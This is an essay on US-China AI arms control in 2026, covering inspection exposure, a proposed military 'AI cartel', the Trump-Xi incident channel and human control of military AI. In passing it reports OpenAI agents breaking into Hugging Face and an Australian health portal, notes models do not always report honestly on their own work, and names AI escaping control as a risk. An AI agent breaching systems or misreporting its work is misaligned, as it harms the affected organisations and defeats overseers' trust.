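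By their argument, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants, is a poor model for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors who examined a leading AI model might learn about the company's training data and commercial methods, and about weaknesses in any weapon that used the same model. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risks of such openness "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint.

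How much a government will let inspectors see depends on how much danger it sees in an unrestrained race. A government that feared losing control of AI within a year might accept a great deal of exposure. A limit on the total size of training runs would also avoid part of this exposure, because military and civilian runs would both count towards it and inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Exposure is a much stronger objection to rules on how labs use AI in their own research, because inspectors would have to see the work itself.

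Technology might reduce the exposure further. A device could compare a training run with the rules and report only whether the developer had complied. Both governments could also agree on an AI inspector that would read a lab's code, give a one-word verdict and then erase its memory. But each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and today's models do not always report honestly on their own work. Basing a treaty on such an inspector would be imprudent until researchers had tried hard to fool it.

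### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, rather than limit AI itself. Members might require military AI to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, carry a verifiable digital watermark, or follow safety procedures that civilian AI would not need.

They compare this to the history of long-range rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while the space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. Governments made these choices for other reasons, but the differences let outsiders tell the two apart.

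Without similar choices, AI will probably make weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could look like a cargo vessel. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours.

Companies might join the cartel because governments would pay more for approved systems, share the cost of compliance, or keep non-members out of valuable markets. These incentives are stronger than goodwill, and the plan would need only a few members at first. It would also give China a role in making the rules, something its officials ask for.

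The plan's weakness is that it cannot prove an unmarked system is civilian. A marker can prove that a system is military, but a country that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the marker off. Members would still need inspections to deter that, although the inspections could concentrate on weapons instead of the whole AI industry.

The proposed cartel would do little to slow the race to AGI, because a company could develop a superintelligence as a civilian product without breaking the cartel's rules, and an army could start using it later. The proposal would be more useful for an agreement on how armed forces use AI, and Trump and Xi may have started work on one in November.

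### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The first meeting was in Beijing, and AI was a minor part of the published results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet from May 17, covers Iran, rare earths, aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI. Fudan University (2026) was more positive and said the visit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. In DigiChina's Stanford forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on technology relations discussed the "uncertain promise" of the dialogue channels the two governments had announced.

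The Washington meeting in September was more specific. Officials prepared for it during trade talks the weekend before, and the headline of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that AI was on the agenda. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on an emergency channel.

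On September 24 Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete on AI but could cooperate even more. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Xi also wanted the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. None of this was a proposal to slow down, and the remark about guarding against each other was probably a complaint about export controls.

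The two governments then published nearly identical accounts of what they had agreed. The American one is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). An article by the staff of ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the relevant wording of both:

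| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

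According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless here because both terms mean AI in general. In a treaty that restricted superintelligence in the stricter sense, though, readers of the American text might think the restrictions covered every AI system.

Berkowitz points out that neither text explains what counts as an incident or how much a government must disclose. The OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face suggests why the channel might be useful. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But a company would first have to notice what its agents had done and tell its own government. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian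 health data portal in June, the Australian government heard nothing until September.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese ministry lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, although the two arrangements might have to work together if an AI system caused a military emergency.

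### Shenzhen and the claim about military AI

The leaders met again for an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Disputes over chips were in the background, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. But at the wider summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful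 management. The Chinese ministry's account reports Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism.

Trump objected to global rules and Xi asked for bilateral coordination, so their positions are compatible with a deal between the two countries. Neither leader proposed limiting the pace of development.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement. The broader version would apply to a drone that chose its own target, while the narrower one might apply only to the decision to start the operation.

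Xinhua's report from the day of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but no agreement on military AI. The leaders may have reached an understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or Bessent may have interpreted Xi's remark generously. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two countries do have a precedent, since Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

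Talk of agreed "minimum guardrails" for AI also goes further than these documents. The American fact sheet on Beijing contains none, and the AI item in the September texts includes only the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. It would be safer to call human control a principle that both governments endorse than a guardrail they have put in place.

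It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Before the trip, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks afterwards records a session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have served as the exchange, but specialists need more than part of an hour to compare testing methods. Earlier official AI talks began in Geneva in May 2024 and never reached a second session under Biden.

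Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have to deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. Reports on the agenda mention no AI agreement. Officials could still use the occasion to publish the rules for the incident channel, set a date for the next session of the dialogue, or put the understanding on military AI in writing.

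None of the published results of the three meetings commits either country to slow AI development.

### Which steps could lead to a slowdown

The incident channel and the rule on military decisions would mainly reduce the risk of accidental war. Both countries could keep these promises without slowing their labs. The rule on military decisions would also be hard to check, since inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

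Shared testing methods would make a slowdown more likely. An agreement to stop at a certain capability, such as fully automated AI research, would require both governments to measure that capability in the same way. If American and Chinese evaluators ran the same tests on the same model and got different results, they could find out why before anything important depended on the answer. They could begin with open-weight models, which both sides can already examine without revealing secrets.

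An exchange of chip counts would help even more, because it would give each side figures to compare with its own intelligence. The governments could also install monitoring devices in one data centre in each country and invite the other's engineers to try to defeat them. This trial would show whether the devices worked, without committing either government to slowing down. A government that intended to cheat would also be less eager to help improve the devices.

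Mitre and Predd's list of five national security problems suggests which subjects talks could begin with. Neither government gains if amateurs learn to make biological weapons or an AI escapes human control, so both have reason to share warnings about these dangers. They have much less reason to be open about anything that might become a "wonder weapon". But the same model could be relevant to both a shared danger and a weapon, so talks about the danger would eventually raise questions about military secrets.

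Karl Mueller, writing on reassurance in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that when a government's actions and words conflict, foreigners will usually believe the actions. He adds that promises work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. Washington could apply this to chips by approving sales to China a few months at a time while inspections went ahead. If China blocked the inspectors, it would lose the next delivery, and the United States would have risked only the chips it had already sent. China would want similar protection against an American government that took the information from the inspections and then stopped the sales.

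Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The checks could help with verification if they covered training as well as finished products. The proposal fits Xi's statements on human control fairly well, but it may be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules, and it would not in itself slow AI development.

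The Cold War gives some reason to hope that talks can progress quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty followed years of negotiation and was not a result of the hotline. It was possible partly because each side could detect such tests from a distance. The three governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to check for them.

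An AI agreement could begin with a limit on only the largest training runs, which need the most chips and power. It would leave out small projects and new algorithms, as the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. The nuclear powers kept testing underground and improving their weapons for decades. Omissions from an AI agreement could matter much sooner, because every improvement in algorithms would let developers do more below the limit.
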